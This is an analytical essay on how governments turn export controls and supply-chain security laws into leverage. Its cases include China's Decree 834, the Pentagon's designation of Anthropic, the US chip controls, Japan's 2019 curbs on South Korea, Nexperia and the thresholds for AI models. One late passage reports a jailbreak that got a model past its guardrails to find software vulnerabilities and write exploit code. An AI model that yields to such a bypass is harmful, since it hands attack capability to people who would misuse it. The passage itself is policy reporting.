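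American reviews assess the danger of having a foreign supplier, while Article 15 addresses the danger that one will leave. Morgan Lewis' *China Enacts First Comprehensive Regulations on Industrial and Supply Chain Security* (2026) warns that the decree does not define its main terms or require proof that a company meant harm, so ordinary commercial decisions could lead to an investigation. Zhong Lun gives the example of a headquarters that moves a production line from China to South-East Asia to diversify. A trade ban would only prolong any shortage caused by the company's departure, so the article is probably more useful to Beijing as a threat.

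Lawyers disagree about whether Article 13, which covers gathering information on supply chains inside China, creates a new ban. Zhong Lun describes it as a ban on unauthorised inquiries and a direct counter to audits that foreign laws require, such as checks for forced labour. The law firm Steptoe says it merely refers to existing law. The text supports Steptoe's reading, because it covers only people who break Chinese laws or rules while gathering information. The difference may be small in practice, because China's laws on data and espionage are already broad and suppliers may stop answering questionnaires to be safe. American importers that must show their goods involve no forced labour would then have trouble getting evidence.

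Steptoe notes that companies are easier targets if they cite foreign sanctions, rather than business reasons, when they drop a Chinese partner. Morgan Lewis advises clients to document a commercial rationale for these decisions. The decree will therefore probably lead companies to record a different reason for leaving rather than to stay. Decree No. 835, the companion measure against foreign extraterritorial rules, encourages the same practice.

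### Printers and copiers

On 5 August 2026, eight days after the FCC listed inverters and robots, MOFCOM opened an investigation into imported office printers and copiers with foreign system software. Xinhua's *China launches national security probe into imported office equipment featuring foreign software* (2026) explains that this means drivers or embedded software that foreigners develop, test or maintain. The probe was China's first national security investigation into foreign trade. The ministry has 12 months to finish, or longer in special circumstances.

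The investigation was part of a package of five countermeasures, which CISTEC's *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026) translates and explains. China matched the American measures quite closely. After the FCC shut out new foreign drones, MOFCOM ordered strict case-by-case checks on exports of drones, key parts and drone technology to the United States. After the FCC stopped recognising test laboratories and certifiers controlled by blacklisted Chinese bodies, China banned dealings with Compliance Testing, an Arizona laboratory, and stopped using certifiers in the United States for follow-up factory inspections under its own compulsory product mark. Another measure targeted six American organisations, including the group Human Rights in China, in response to a separate American ban on imports from about 40 Chinese firms over forced labour in Xinjiang.

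The closest American model for the printer investigation is Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which presidents have used to put tariffs on steel and other goods. The Commerce Department first investigates whether imports threaten national security, and it considers whether domestic industry can meet the country's needs. MOFCOM is asking much the same about printers, along with how far China depends on foreign suppliers. In Xinhua's *Experts say China's first national security investigation in foreign trade* (2026), the researcher Zhang Monan acknowledges that the United States and the European Union already have mature procedures of this type. China added a test of who writes and maintains the software, which is a better guide to the risk of tampering than the FCC's test of where the factory is. China's test is just as broad, though, because it covers software from every foreign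 country.

Security officials have good reason to worry about office printers, which handle confidential documents, often keep copies on an internal drive, and take software updates from the manufacturer. But imports have about half of the Chinese market, and domestic producers with fully independent technology have less than a quarter, so restrictions could also greatly benefit Chinese businesses. A purchasing rule for government offices would address much of the security risk. Shi Xiaoli, a Beijing law professor, defends the investigation as limited to products closely connected with national security, unlike some foreign investigations that cover entire industries. The comparison is fair, but CISTEC warns that the investigation could cover a wide range of machines and affect Japanese manufacturers, which had no part in the FCC's decisions.

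MOFCOM called its package restrained, demanded that Washington withdraw its measures and threatened further steps if Washington added new ones. Admitting Chinese robots, however, is an FCC decision that would not make a printer any safer. Beijing opened the case as a bargaining move, though the investigators may still reach an honest conclusion about the software.

### Did Washington copy Beijing?

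In June 2023, Chang and Hmaidi, analysts at MERICS, a German institute that studies China, argued that the United States was "emulating" China with the proposed RESTRICT Act. The bipartisan Senate bill would have let the commerce secretary review and ban dealings in technology from six countries, including China and Russia, and take "any mitigation measure", even against dangers that had not yet appeared. Chang and Hmaidi thought it resembled the laws behind the Didi and Micron cases. Companies cannot tell in advance what will break such a law, and the uncertainty keeps them obedient. The bill's main sponsor, Senator Mark Warner, wanted a general power because he saw dealing with foreign technology one app at a time as a game of "whack-a-mole".

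The resemblance is real, but it is weak evidence of copying. The bill's drafters already had an American model, the 2019 order on technology transactions, which gave the Commerce Department broad discretion over companies from adversary countries. The bill also named the countries it targeted, which Chinese security laws seldom do. Congress never passed the bill, but in 2024 it passed a law that targeted TikTok and ByteDance by name and let the companies challenge it in court.

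The FCC's exemptions resemble Chinese policy more closely. Applicants to the American agencies must now present a timetable for moving production to the United States. Beijing has long pressed foreign companies to produce and do research in China in return for access to its market, and Zhong Lun expects Decree No. 834 to push them further towards "In China, For China". But most governments want local factories, and American officials could easily have thought of the requirement without a Chinese example.

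### The designation of Anthropic

The United States has used a supply-chain power against one of its own companies, as China did with Didi. In March 2026 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, designated the AI developer Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The contract terms barred its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce these terms by technical means or directly see what the Defense Department did with the model. In autumn 2025 the department asked it to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary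 Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which allows the government to compel companies to supply essential goods.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could not do business with it. The department then made two formal designations, one under a defence procurement statute and one under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

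The department mainly argues that a supplier that reserves a say over lawful operations makes its product unreliable just when soldiers depend on it. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the military. Thayer (2026) makes the same case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. A company may criticise the government and decline its business, Thayer argues, but a critical supplier cannot keep control over lawful military uses. The department also said that Anthropic's hostility in the press had destroyed its trust in the company. The department's lawyer told the appeals court that it chose a designation over a milder measure because it had to act quickly, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

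Anthropic replied that it had been open about its terms, had no ties to foreign adversaries and did not think Claude reliable enough for the two uses. If the department disliked the terms, it could buy from another company, and Anthropic had offered to help it switch. Congress requires agencies to consider less intrusive measures like this first. Anthropic also argued that the government was violating the First Amendment by punishing it for its public statements.

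In August, Judge Rita Lin of the California court agreed with Anthropic on nearly every point. She held that the designation under the defence statute was unlawful retaliation, that the company had not had a fair hearing beforehand, and that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin also thought it telling that Hegseth had proposed to treat the company as essential to national security days before calling it a threat.

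The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears challenges under the 2018 act, upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports the majority's view that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The judges disagreed about the act's definition, which covers the risk that someone will "sabotage", "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise manipulate" a system. Anthropic argued that these terms meant hostile acts. The majority held that "manipulate" can simply mean to control something skilfully, so what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Judge Karen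 Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant deception and subversion, and that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was neither.

CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, says the ruling could turn a protection against foreign spying into a way of coercing suppliers. CCIA has an interest in saying so, but the record supports it, since Hegseth set a deadline and named the concession that would avert the designation. One way to tell denial from coercion is to ask whether the concession is related to the danger, and the ruling makes that test less useful. If a supplier's terms are themselves the security risk, giving them up removes the risk, so any demand the department makes can pass the test. Article 15 of China's Decree No. 834 has the same weakness, because it too can count a supplier's refusal as a threat without proof of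 bad intent. The decree appeared five weeks after the designation, and neither government is likely to have taken the idea from the other.

Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as open in mid-November. The California judgment, which was in force when the D.C. Circuit ruled, concerns a different statute, so only one of the two designations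 still stands. Axios reported that when the courts were divided in the same way in May, Anthropic could not sign new defence contracts but could keep working for other agencies.

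## How a safety control becomes a means of pressure

The Defense Department acted against Anthropic under existing statutes, which Congress had passed to keep sabotage and spying out of government systems. Most governments that repurpose a control also rely on existing law, because it gives them enough discretion. Five features help create that discretion.

| Feature | What officials can do with it | Case |
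|---|---|---|
| No firm definition of "national security" | Control goods of little military value | US limits on ethane, 2025 |
| Case-by-case licensing | Tighten supply to one country | Japan's curbs on chip chemicals for South Korea, 2019 |
| Commercial data from applicants | Learn which buyers depend on the goods | US licences for Nvidia's H200 chip, 2026 |
| Weak court review | Stretch the law with little risk of losing a case | Changji Esquel's challenge to the Entity List |
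| Suspension at will | Offer relief as a concession | US limits on chip-design software, 2025 |

In spring 2025, after China had restricted rare earths, BIS sent letters telling individual companies that they now needed licences to sell China chip-design software and ethane, a gas used to make plastics. Such letters are usually a narrow stopgap. BIS told one ethane exporter that the gas might go to military users, but CSIS sees no clear connection between ethane and national security. Restricting it did put pressure on China, because Chinese plants had bought equipment to run on American ethane and could not easily switch away from it. BIS also suspended licences it had already granted for machine tools and aviation equipment.

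The case for controlling the design software was stronger, since engineers cannot design an advanced chip without it. But BIS withdrew both controls within weeks, after China promised in June to issue rare-earth licences, even though neither product had become safer. Beijing meanwhile moved funding to Chinese makers of design software, and according to CSIS its sense of urgency continued after the American controls ended.

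Courts do little to stop this. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which companies normally challenge American agencies. When the textile company Changji Esquel sued over its place on the Entity List, it had to show that BIS had plainly exceeded its legal powers, which is much harder than showing that BIS had been unreasonable. It lost. Companies can still bring constitutional claims.

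None of the five features is new. Together they make it possible to repurpose a safety control, but a government also needs a motive and something that others cannot easily buy elsewhere. American presidents had both during the Cold War.

### CoCom and the growth of control lists

CoCom, the Western export control committee, began around 1949 as an informal "gentlemen's agreement". Its members wanted to disturb trade as little as possible, so they meant to control only what mattered to Soviet military strength. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, concludes that the embargo was fairly narrow in the 1960s and worked reasonably well. It then traces how the American controls grew.

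The controls grew partly because officials changed their view of what was dangerous. In the 1970s American officials decided that knowing how to design and make a product mattered more than having it. The Bucy Report of 1976 made this argument, and the Pentagon drew up a list of critical technologies in fifteen broad areas, including software, sensors and computer networking. A rule about trucks or computers can distinguish between a farm and a tank regiment, but the same know-how serves civilian and military factories. The Bucy Report even favoured controls on ordinary commercial computers, on the grounds that using them gave Soviet society "cultural preparedness" for advanced technology, reasoning that could apply to almost any useful machine.

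Members of Congress who distrusted détente also pushed for tighter controls. They publicised cases in which Western trade had helped the Soviet army, such as when Soviet units drove into Afghanistan in 1979 in trucks from a plant with Western equipment. Officials learned that it was safer to control too much than too little. In the 1980s the Pentagon insisted on keeping controls on personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop.

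Presidents also used the controls as rewards and punishments. Carter and Reagan invoked them over the trial of the dissident Anatoly Shcharansky, the invasion of Afghanistan and the crisis in Poland. Some of Carter's advisers wanted to restrict oil and gas exploration equipment, whose export CoCom allowed, to influence Soviet behaviour. At other times the State Department wanted to relax controls to help secure an arms control agreement. Exporters complained of "light switch" diplomacy. This record, like Nixon's easing of controls on China, is evidence against CSIS's claim that export controls were never bargaining chips, although the 1979 statute allowed controls for foreign policy reasons.

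America's partners refused to let CoCom become "a political instrument" and objected when the United States presented foreign policy aims as national security. A president could change American rules alone but needed the other members' consent to change CoCom's common list.

CoCom's members could ask for exceptions to its control list, so a longer list did not necessarily mean a tighter embargo. During the détente of the 1970s, they asked for thousands of exceptions a year. One allowed an American company to sell grinding machines that probably helped the Soviets improve their missile guidance. Members also cut the list heavily in 1990 and 1991, when the Soviet bloc was collapsing, and dissolved the committee in 1994. Control lists seem to grow while tension lasts, and the present rivalry may last for decades. A former Biden administration official said that keeping the list of controlled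 technologies small had been a daily battle.

### The aims of the October 2022 chip controls

On 7 October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security required licences to send the most advanced computing chips to anyone in China, and it restricted the equipment for making advanced chips there. By default, it would refuse most applications. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gives mainly military reasons, including Chinese work on nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles and faster military decision-making. It also cites the surveillance of Chinese citizens.

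Three weeks earlier, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had given a broader reason. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said the United States had previously tried to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" in certain technologies, but now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. He also cited the restrictions on Russia as evidence that export controls could be "a new strategic asset" for imposing costs on adversaries. In ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*, the export control lawyer Kevin Wolf called the speech "a transformational document".

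The break with earlier policy was only partial. CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023) explains that Washington had earlier blocked both chips with a likely military use and exports that would erode its advantage in commercial technologies with possible military applications. Under the 2018 statute, technological leadership was already part of national security, so Sullivan could announce a new aim without asking Congress for anything.

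The controls responded to a real military risk. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* reports on a WireScreen study of more than 3,800 Chinese military procurement tenders from 2019 to 2025. Military units and academies asked for specific models of advanced chips or computing equipment 540 times, and nearly half of those requests were for two controlled Nvidia chips, the A100 and A800. WireScreen found that the controls led to failed tenders and shortages but did not cut the military off. WireScreen sells data on Chinese businesses and so has some interest in the subject, but CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026) also draws on Chinese procurement documents.

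Tenders show that the Chinese military wanted the chips, but not that Washington had to restrict sales to every civilian buyer too. BIS argued that the wider restriction was necessary because China deliberately mixes civilian and military research and an exporter often cannot tell where a chip will end up. That argument is reasonable and resembles the Bucy Report's.

The October controls were denial rather than coercion, since Washington asked Beijing for nothing in return. But their new aim, the largest possible lead over China, made them easier to bargain with later. A firm can stop supplying a missile programme, but China could satisfy this aim only by giving up on advanced chips, so the controls had no natural end. They also restricted products that much of Chinese industry wanted, which made relief valuable.

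### Licences for a share of the revenue

Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip, to stay within the American limits. The Trump administration restricted it anyway in April 2025, then agreed to license sales again in the June deal over rare earths. It granted licences in August, and officials told Nvidia they expected 15% of the revenue.

The legal basis was unclear. The export control act bars the government from charging a fee to consider a licence application, and the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Several former officials questioned whether the arrangement was lawful, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025), and a BIS official pointed out that the licences did not mention the payment. Nvidia stated in a filing, quoted in Capital Brief's *Nvidia beats earnings, launches US$60b buyback but shares fall*, that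 the government had published no regulation requiring the payment and that the company had not yet shipped any H20s under the licences. Fortune (2025) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was already presenting the arrangement as a model for other companies. A company that has just received a valuable licence has little reason to challenge its terms in court, so even a clear legal ban on fees may have little effect.

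In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, this time for 25%. The government then found a better way to collect:

1. The licence requires an American laboratory to test samples of the chips in the United States before they go to China. Most Nvidia chips come from factories abroad, so the company has to import them first.
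2. From 15 January 2026, the day BIS's new licensing rule took effect, the United States put a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips that were not for use in the country, according to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*.
3. Importers can often reclaim a tariff when they re-export the goods. For this tariff they cannot, as EY (2026) notes.

A batch of H200 chips worth $1 million at the American border would owe a tariff of $250,000 on its way to Shenzhen. Nvidia confirmed that the inspection requirement makes every H200 it ships under the programme subject to the tariff. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* suggests that the tariff may be a way round the ban on licence fees. Testing has a security purpose, because it confirms that a chip is no more powerful than the seller claims. The tariff has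 no security purpose, because paying it does not change how useful an H200 would be to the Chinese military.

This repurposed the control but mostly did not coerce China, since the government was demanding the money from an American exporter. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) also uses the licence to protect supply at home. It requires an exporter to certify that sales to China will not delay any American customer's order, and it caps the number of units shipped to China at half the number the exporter ships to buyers in the United States.

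To apply, the exporter must disclose how many of the chips it has sold in the United States and provide supply data. It must also describe how the Chinese customer screens its own users and guards the hardware, and list remote users who are located in, or have parent companies in, China, Russia and six other places. Officials have a security reason to ask, because a Chinese cloud company could rent the chips to an army laboratory. Washington also learns from the answers which Chinese companies rely on American computing power, and how much, which a government would want to know before cutting someone off. There is no public evidence that BIS has used the data that way. In 2025 foreign manufacturers raised a similar concern about China's rare-earth licences, for which MOFCOM wanted production details and customer lists.

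The administration defended the sales on their merits. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in a bureau statement that controls "should evolve with changes in technology". ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) argues that the H200 belongs to a chip family from 2022 and that the ban had been helping Beijing, which wants its companies to buy Chinese chips anyway. This would be a good reason to lift the control, but not to charge for lifting it.

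Critics thought the rule contradicted itself. McGuire wrote in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* that it treats the chips as a security risk and then offers a way to sell them. He estimated that the cap would allow about a million H200s, enough to raise the AI computing power China installed in 2026 by 250% over what its own chips could provide. He also doubted that the Commerce Department could prove any certification false. IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* adds that the policy was failing at its stated goal because the sales were not slowing China's effort to replace American chips.

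McGuire's million chips did not arrive. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals. The department had cleared about ten Chinese firms by May, yet in July Kessler told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By then China was also limiting the trade. In August, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Beijing was admitting small numbers of the chips under its own import licences. Washington had set a price on access to a chip that the Chinese government was slow to let its companies buy.

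### Japan and South Korea, 2019

Japan and South Korea are both American allies, and neither treats the other as a military rival. In July 2019 Japan nonetheless tightened its export controls on three chemicals that South Korean companies used to make chips and displays: hydrogen fluoride, fluorinated polyimide and photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used to print circuits. Japanese firms made most of the world's supply of the grades that Samsung and other Korean manufacturers needed.

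Japanese exporters had been able to send these chemicals to South Korea under bulk licences that lasted for years. The trade ministry did not ban any exports, but it began to require a separate application for each contract, and a review could take about 90 days. In August Japan also took South Korea off its "white list" of trusted countries, which exposed many other goods to closer checks.

Relations between Japan and South Korea had been bad since October 2018, when South Korea's Supreme Court ordered a Japanese steelmaker to compensate Koreans who had done forced labour for it during the Second World War. The Japanese government held that a 1965 treaty had settled all such claims. Hiroshige Seko, Japan's trade minister, mentioned the dispute when he explained why trust had broken down. The government denied that it was retaliating and pointed to weaknesses in South Korean export controls: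 too few staff, gaps in the law on unlisted goods, and no meetings between the two countries' officials for several years.

These concerns were plausible, and by spring 2020 South Korea had responded by amending its law, hiring more staff and resuming the meetings. Japan still kept the curbs. It lifted those on the three chemicals in March 2023, days after a new South Korean government announced that a Korean foundation, not the Japanese companies, would pay the victims, and it restored South Korea to the white list that summer. Japan said that further talks had satisfied it about South Korean controls. That may be partly true, but the timing followed the labour dispute much more closely than the reforms.

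Japan thus used case-by-case licensing to pressure one country, justified it with a broad appeal to security and trust, and ended it as part of a diplomatic settlement. Japan gained little. South Korean chip production continued because Japan approved many licences. Meanwhile, Korean firms moved much of their hydrogen fluoride business to other suppliers. Seoul also took Japan off its own white list within weeks, so even allies copied each other's controls.

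### Nexperia, 2025

The Nexperia dispute caught a smaller government, the Netherlands, between the United States and China. Nexperia is a Dutch company that makes cheap, simple chips, and carmakers use hundreds of them in every vehicle. Its owner, Wingtech, was a Chinese company on the US Entity List, so the US 50% rule of 29 September 2025 would have extended the list's export restrictions to Nexperia.

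The next day the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. It let him block company decisions for a year if they threatened the supply of essential goods. He said he feared that Nexperia's Chinese chief executive would move technology and production out of Europe. A week later an Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive over alleged mismanagement. Court papers showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that the chief executive would almost certainly have to leave if Nexperia wanted an exemption from the American restrictions.

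On 4 October MOFCOM barred Nexperia's Chinese unit from exporting finished chips. Most of the company's chips pass through China for packaging, and within weeks carmakers on several continents were cutting production or warning that they would have to. The chips used old technology and had no special military value, so China's ban is best understood as coercion. After Trump and Xi met in Busan on 30 October, the ministry began granting exemptions for civilian orders, the same way other licensing systems release goods. On 19 November Karremans suspended his order and called this a show of goodwill.

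The Dutch side is harder to judge. There was some reason to lift the order, since the act exists to protect supplies and supplies had begun to move again. But Karremans had originally feared the Chinese owner's plans, and a few weeks of exemptions did not resolve that fear. The outcome also differed from the American and Chinese truces in that the measures imposed by an independent court under company law stayed in force, because Karremans had no power to trade them away.

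Japan and the Netherlands each had an older, broadly worded law that a minister could apply or suspend alone, so the pattern is not confined to the United States and China. These two cases don't show how common the pattern is, because controls that officials use only for their original purpose rarely become well known.

### Why the WTO's security exception restrains little

World Trade Organization rules generally prohibit bans and quotas on exports, and they have changed Chinese policy before. In 2014 the organisation ruled against China's export quotas on rare earths, rejecting China's argument that they were for conservation. China abolished them the following year.

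A government that cites security is in a much stronger position. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's main treaty on goods, lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances, including trade in arms and nuclear materials, supplies for the military, and a "war or other emergency in international relations". The words "which it considers" leave much of the judgment to the government taking the action, and the United States has long argued that they leave all of it to that government.

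In a 2019 case about Russia's restrictions on goods crossing its territory from Ukraine, a WTO panel ruled that judges could decide whether an emergency existed. The government also had to describe its security interests in good faith, and its measures had to be plausibly related to those interests. Russia still won, because its conflict with Ukraine was plainly an emergency. Any control on goods that an army could use can easily pass the plausibility test.

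Some governments have lost disputes in which they defended trade measures on security grounds. In December 2022, WTO panels rejected the United States' security defence of its steel and aluminium tariffs because they found no emergency of the kind WTO rules require. American officials said they would not change the tariffs, and the United States appealed. The appeal will probably never be heard, because the United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has had too few members to work since December 2019. A government that loses can therefore keep its measure indefinitely by appealing.

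Even a working WTO court would be slow to deal with this kind of pressure. China requested consultations over the American chip controls in December 2022. South Korea complained about Japan's curbs in September 2019, paused the case, revived it, and then gave it up as part of the 2023 settlement without getting a ruling. WTO remedies normally apply only from the ruling onwards, so a government that imposes a control for six months, wins its concession and lifts the control would normally face no penalty.

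### Controls that kept their purpose

The Australia Group has coordinated controls on chemical and biological weapons materials for four decades without becoming a regular tool of trade bargaining. Mariani describes older regimes like it as targeted and designed around shared security priorities. The group's lists name specific chemicals, organisms and equipment that could be used to make weapons nearly every government has renounced by treaty. When a member refuses a sale, it informs the others, and they agree not to approve essentially the same sale without consulting it. A government that refused to sell a fermenter in order to win a tariff cut would have to justify the refusal to dozens of other governments whose companies make fermenters.

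Nuclear export controls have mostly kept their purpose too. Sellers usually require the buyer to accept international inspection of its nuclear facilities. This condition is directly related to the danger, and inspectors from outside the selling country check compliance. But in 2008 the United States, which wanted a closer partnership with India, persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt it, even though India had tested nuclear weapons and did not accept inspection of all its facilities. The exemption needed every member's agreement, which slowed it and added conditions but did not prevent it. Several members held out until India had repeated its promises on testing and non-proliferation.

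The Australia Group's controls differ from the American and Chinese ones in what they cover, who must agree to change them, and whether a buyer knows what it must do to satisfy them. It is hard to say how much this design has kept them from being used for coercion. Many countries can supply most of the goods on the group's lists, so no member could have gained much by withholding them alone. Advanced chips and rare-earth magnets come from very few places, so a government that controls the supply of either is tempted to use it for pressure in a way that the group's members seldom were.

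## How AI models came under export control

The most capable AI models, like advanced chips and rare-earth magnets, come from very few places, and a handful of companies in the United States and China make nearly all of them. Since 2025, both governments have tried to control who abroad can have these models. Several of the laws use the same threshold, 10^26, which first appeared in an American reporting rule in 2023 and then in a draft Chinese export catalogue in 2026.

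### A threshold of 10^26 operations

Developers train a model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, which takes an enormous number of additions and multiplications. A training-compute threshold is a count of those operations above which a legal duty applies. An Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, might perform about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would take about 290 days to perform 10^26 operations.

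President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. They also had to share the results of safety tests and explain how they protected the model's weights, the parameters needed to run a copy. Outside estimates put GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, at about a fifth of that threshold, so the requirement was meant for the next generation of models. The order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

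These numbers applied only until the Commerce Department defined better technical conditions, which it was then supposed to keep up to date. The department had not finished defining them when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

A rough threshold is good enough for a reporting requirement, because a developer whose harmless model exceeds it only has to file an unnecessary report. Developers can estimate how many operations training will take before it starts, and nobody has to agree on how to test a model for danger.

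A week before Biden left office, BIS used the same threshold for a stricter requirement. Its AI Diffusion Rule, better known for limiting chip exports, also required a licence to send certain model weights anywhere in the world. The requirement applied to "closed" weights, which the developer keeps private, if the model had used more than 10^26 operations in training (Perkins Coie, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*). *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes this as the first time the United States had placed model weights under export control. BIS also added a foreign direct product rule for weights, so a model that a foreign company trained on advanced American chips could need an American licence too. A badly placed threshold would now have done companies much more harm, because they could not put a covered model in a foreign data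 centre without a licence.

China's commerce ministry opposed the rule and promised to protect China's rights, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US new AI export control rules*. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect, so there is no record of how a licence requirement at 10^26 training operations would have worked in practice.

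California still uses the same number in its frontier AI law, SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026 and defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers of such models must publish information about them and report serious safety incidents to the state, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. The law doesn't restrict exports. It directs a state agency to consider every year whether the definition needs updating.

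| Law | Duty above 10^26 operations | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | Report training and safety tests to the government | Revoked January 2025 |
| US AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Get a licence before sending closed weights abroad | Rescinded May 2025 |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Publish information and report incidents | In force |
| China's draft export catalogue, October 2026 | Get a licence before transferring core model technology abroad | Draft, with a registration duty already in force |

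### The directive of June 2026

The next American control on models used no threshold. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to them in any country, including foreign users in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

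The government has not published the letter, and its reasons are known mostly from second-hand accounts. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes press reports that an American company had alerted senior officials to a "jailbreak", a way to bypass a model's safety guardrails. A user could then have the model find unknown software vulnerabilities and write working code to exploit them. Tech Policy Press mentions another report, from a single source, that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos.

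Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the jailbreak was narrow and consisted essentially of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic also doubted that any developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so it argued that the same standard would stop nearly every new release in the industry. It supported a government power to block unsafe models, but wanted the process to be set out in statute and based on technical facts.

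Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the jailbreak, and the government's concern about misuse had some basis. The models had strong offensive abilities, and Mayer Brown finds support in the public record for a risk involving foreign military intelligence services. But the directive went far beyond that risk. One of its two legal grounds was a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, and the Commerce Department used it to require a licence for a Canadian accountant.

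The legal theory was also new in two ways. BIS had previously treated a model's weights and source code as things a company could export, but not the model itself. It had also said, in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software over the internet was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. A customer who types a question to Fable 5 receives an answer but not the weights. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access, and this suggests that many legislators thought BIS lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority.

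The department eased the control in stages. On 26 June it let "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. On 30 June it lifted the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic had agreed to do in return:

- look for security risks and deal with them
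- work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones
- report malicious activity

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to bring the restrictions back if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

Two of these commitments relate to the stated danger, so most of this looks like a safety control that ended when the supplier took precautions. The commitment on future models is broader because it gave the government a say in releases that nobody had yet found dangerous. It came just after an executive order set up a supposedly voluntary framework for early access to new models. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the department had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, which can include much more than computer security.

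The Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk three months before the June directive, so observers asked whether politics had influenced it. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that officials could use measures against AI risk as leverage over companies, and that access restrictions therefore need political as well as technical scrutiny. No public evidence shows that the directive was a reprisal, and Anthropic called it a misunderstanding. OpenAI, which had no comparable dispute with the Pentagon, also limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

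### What the directive cost American allies

The directive showed allies that Washington could coerce them, although it was not itself coercion because Washington demanded nothing from them. Companies and public bodies in allied countries lost tools they were using, without notice and usually without a right to compensation. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight, and some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch".

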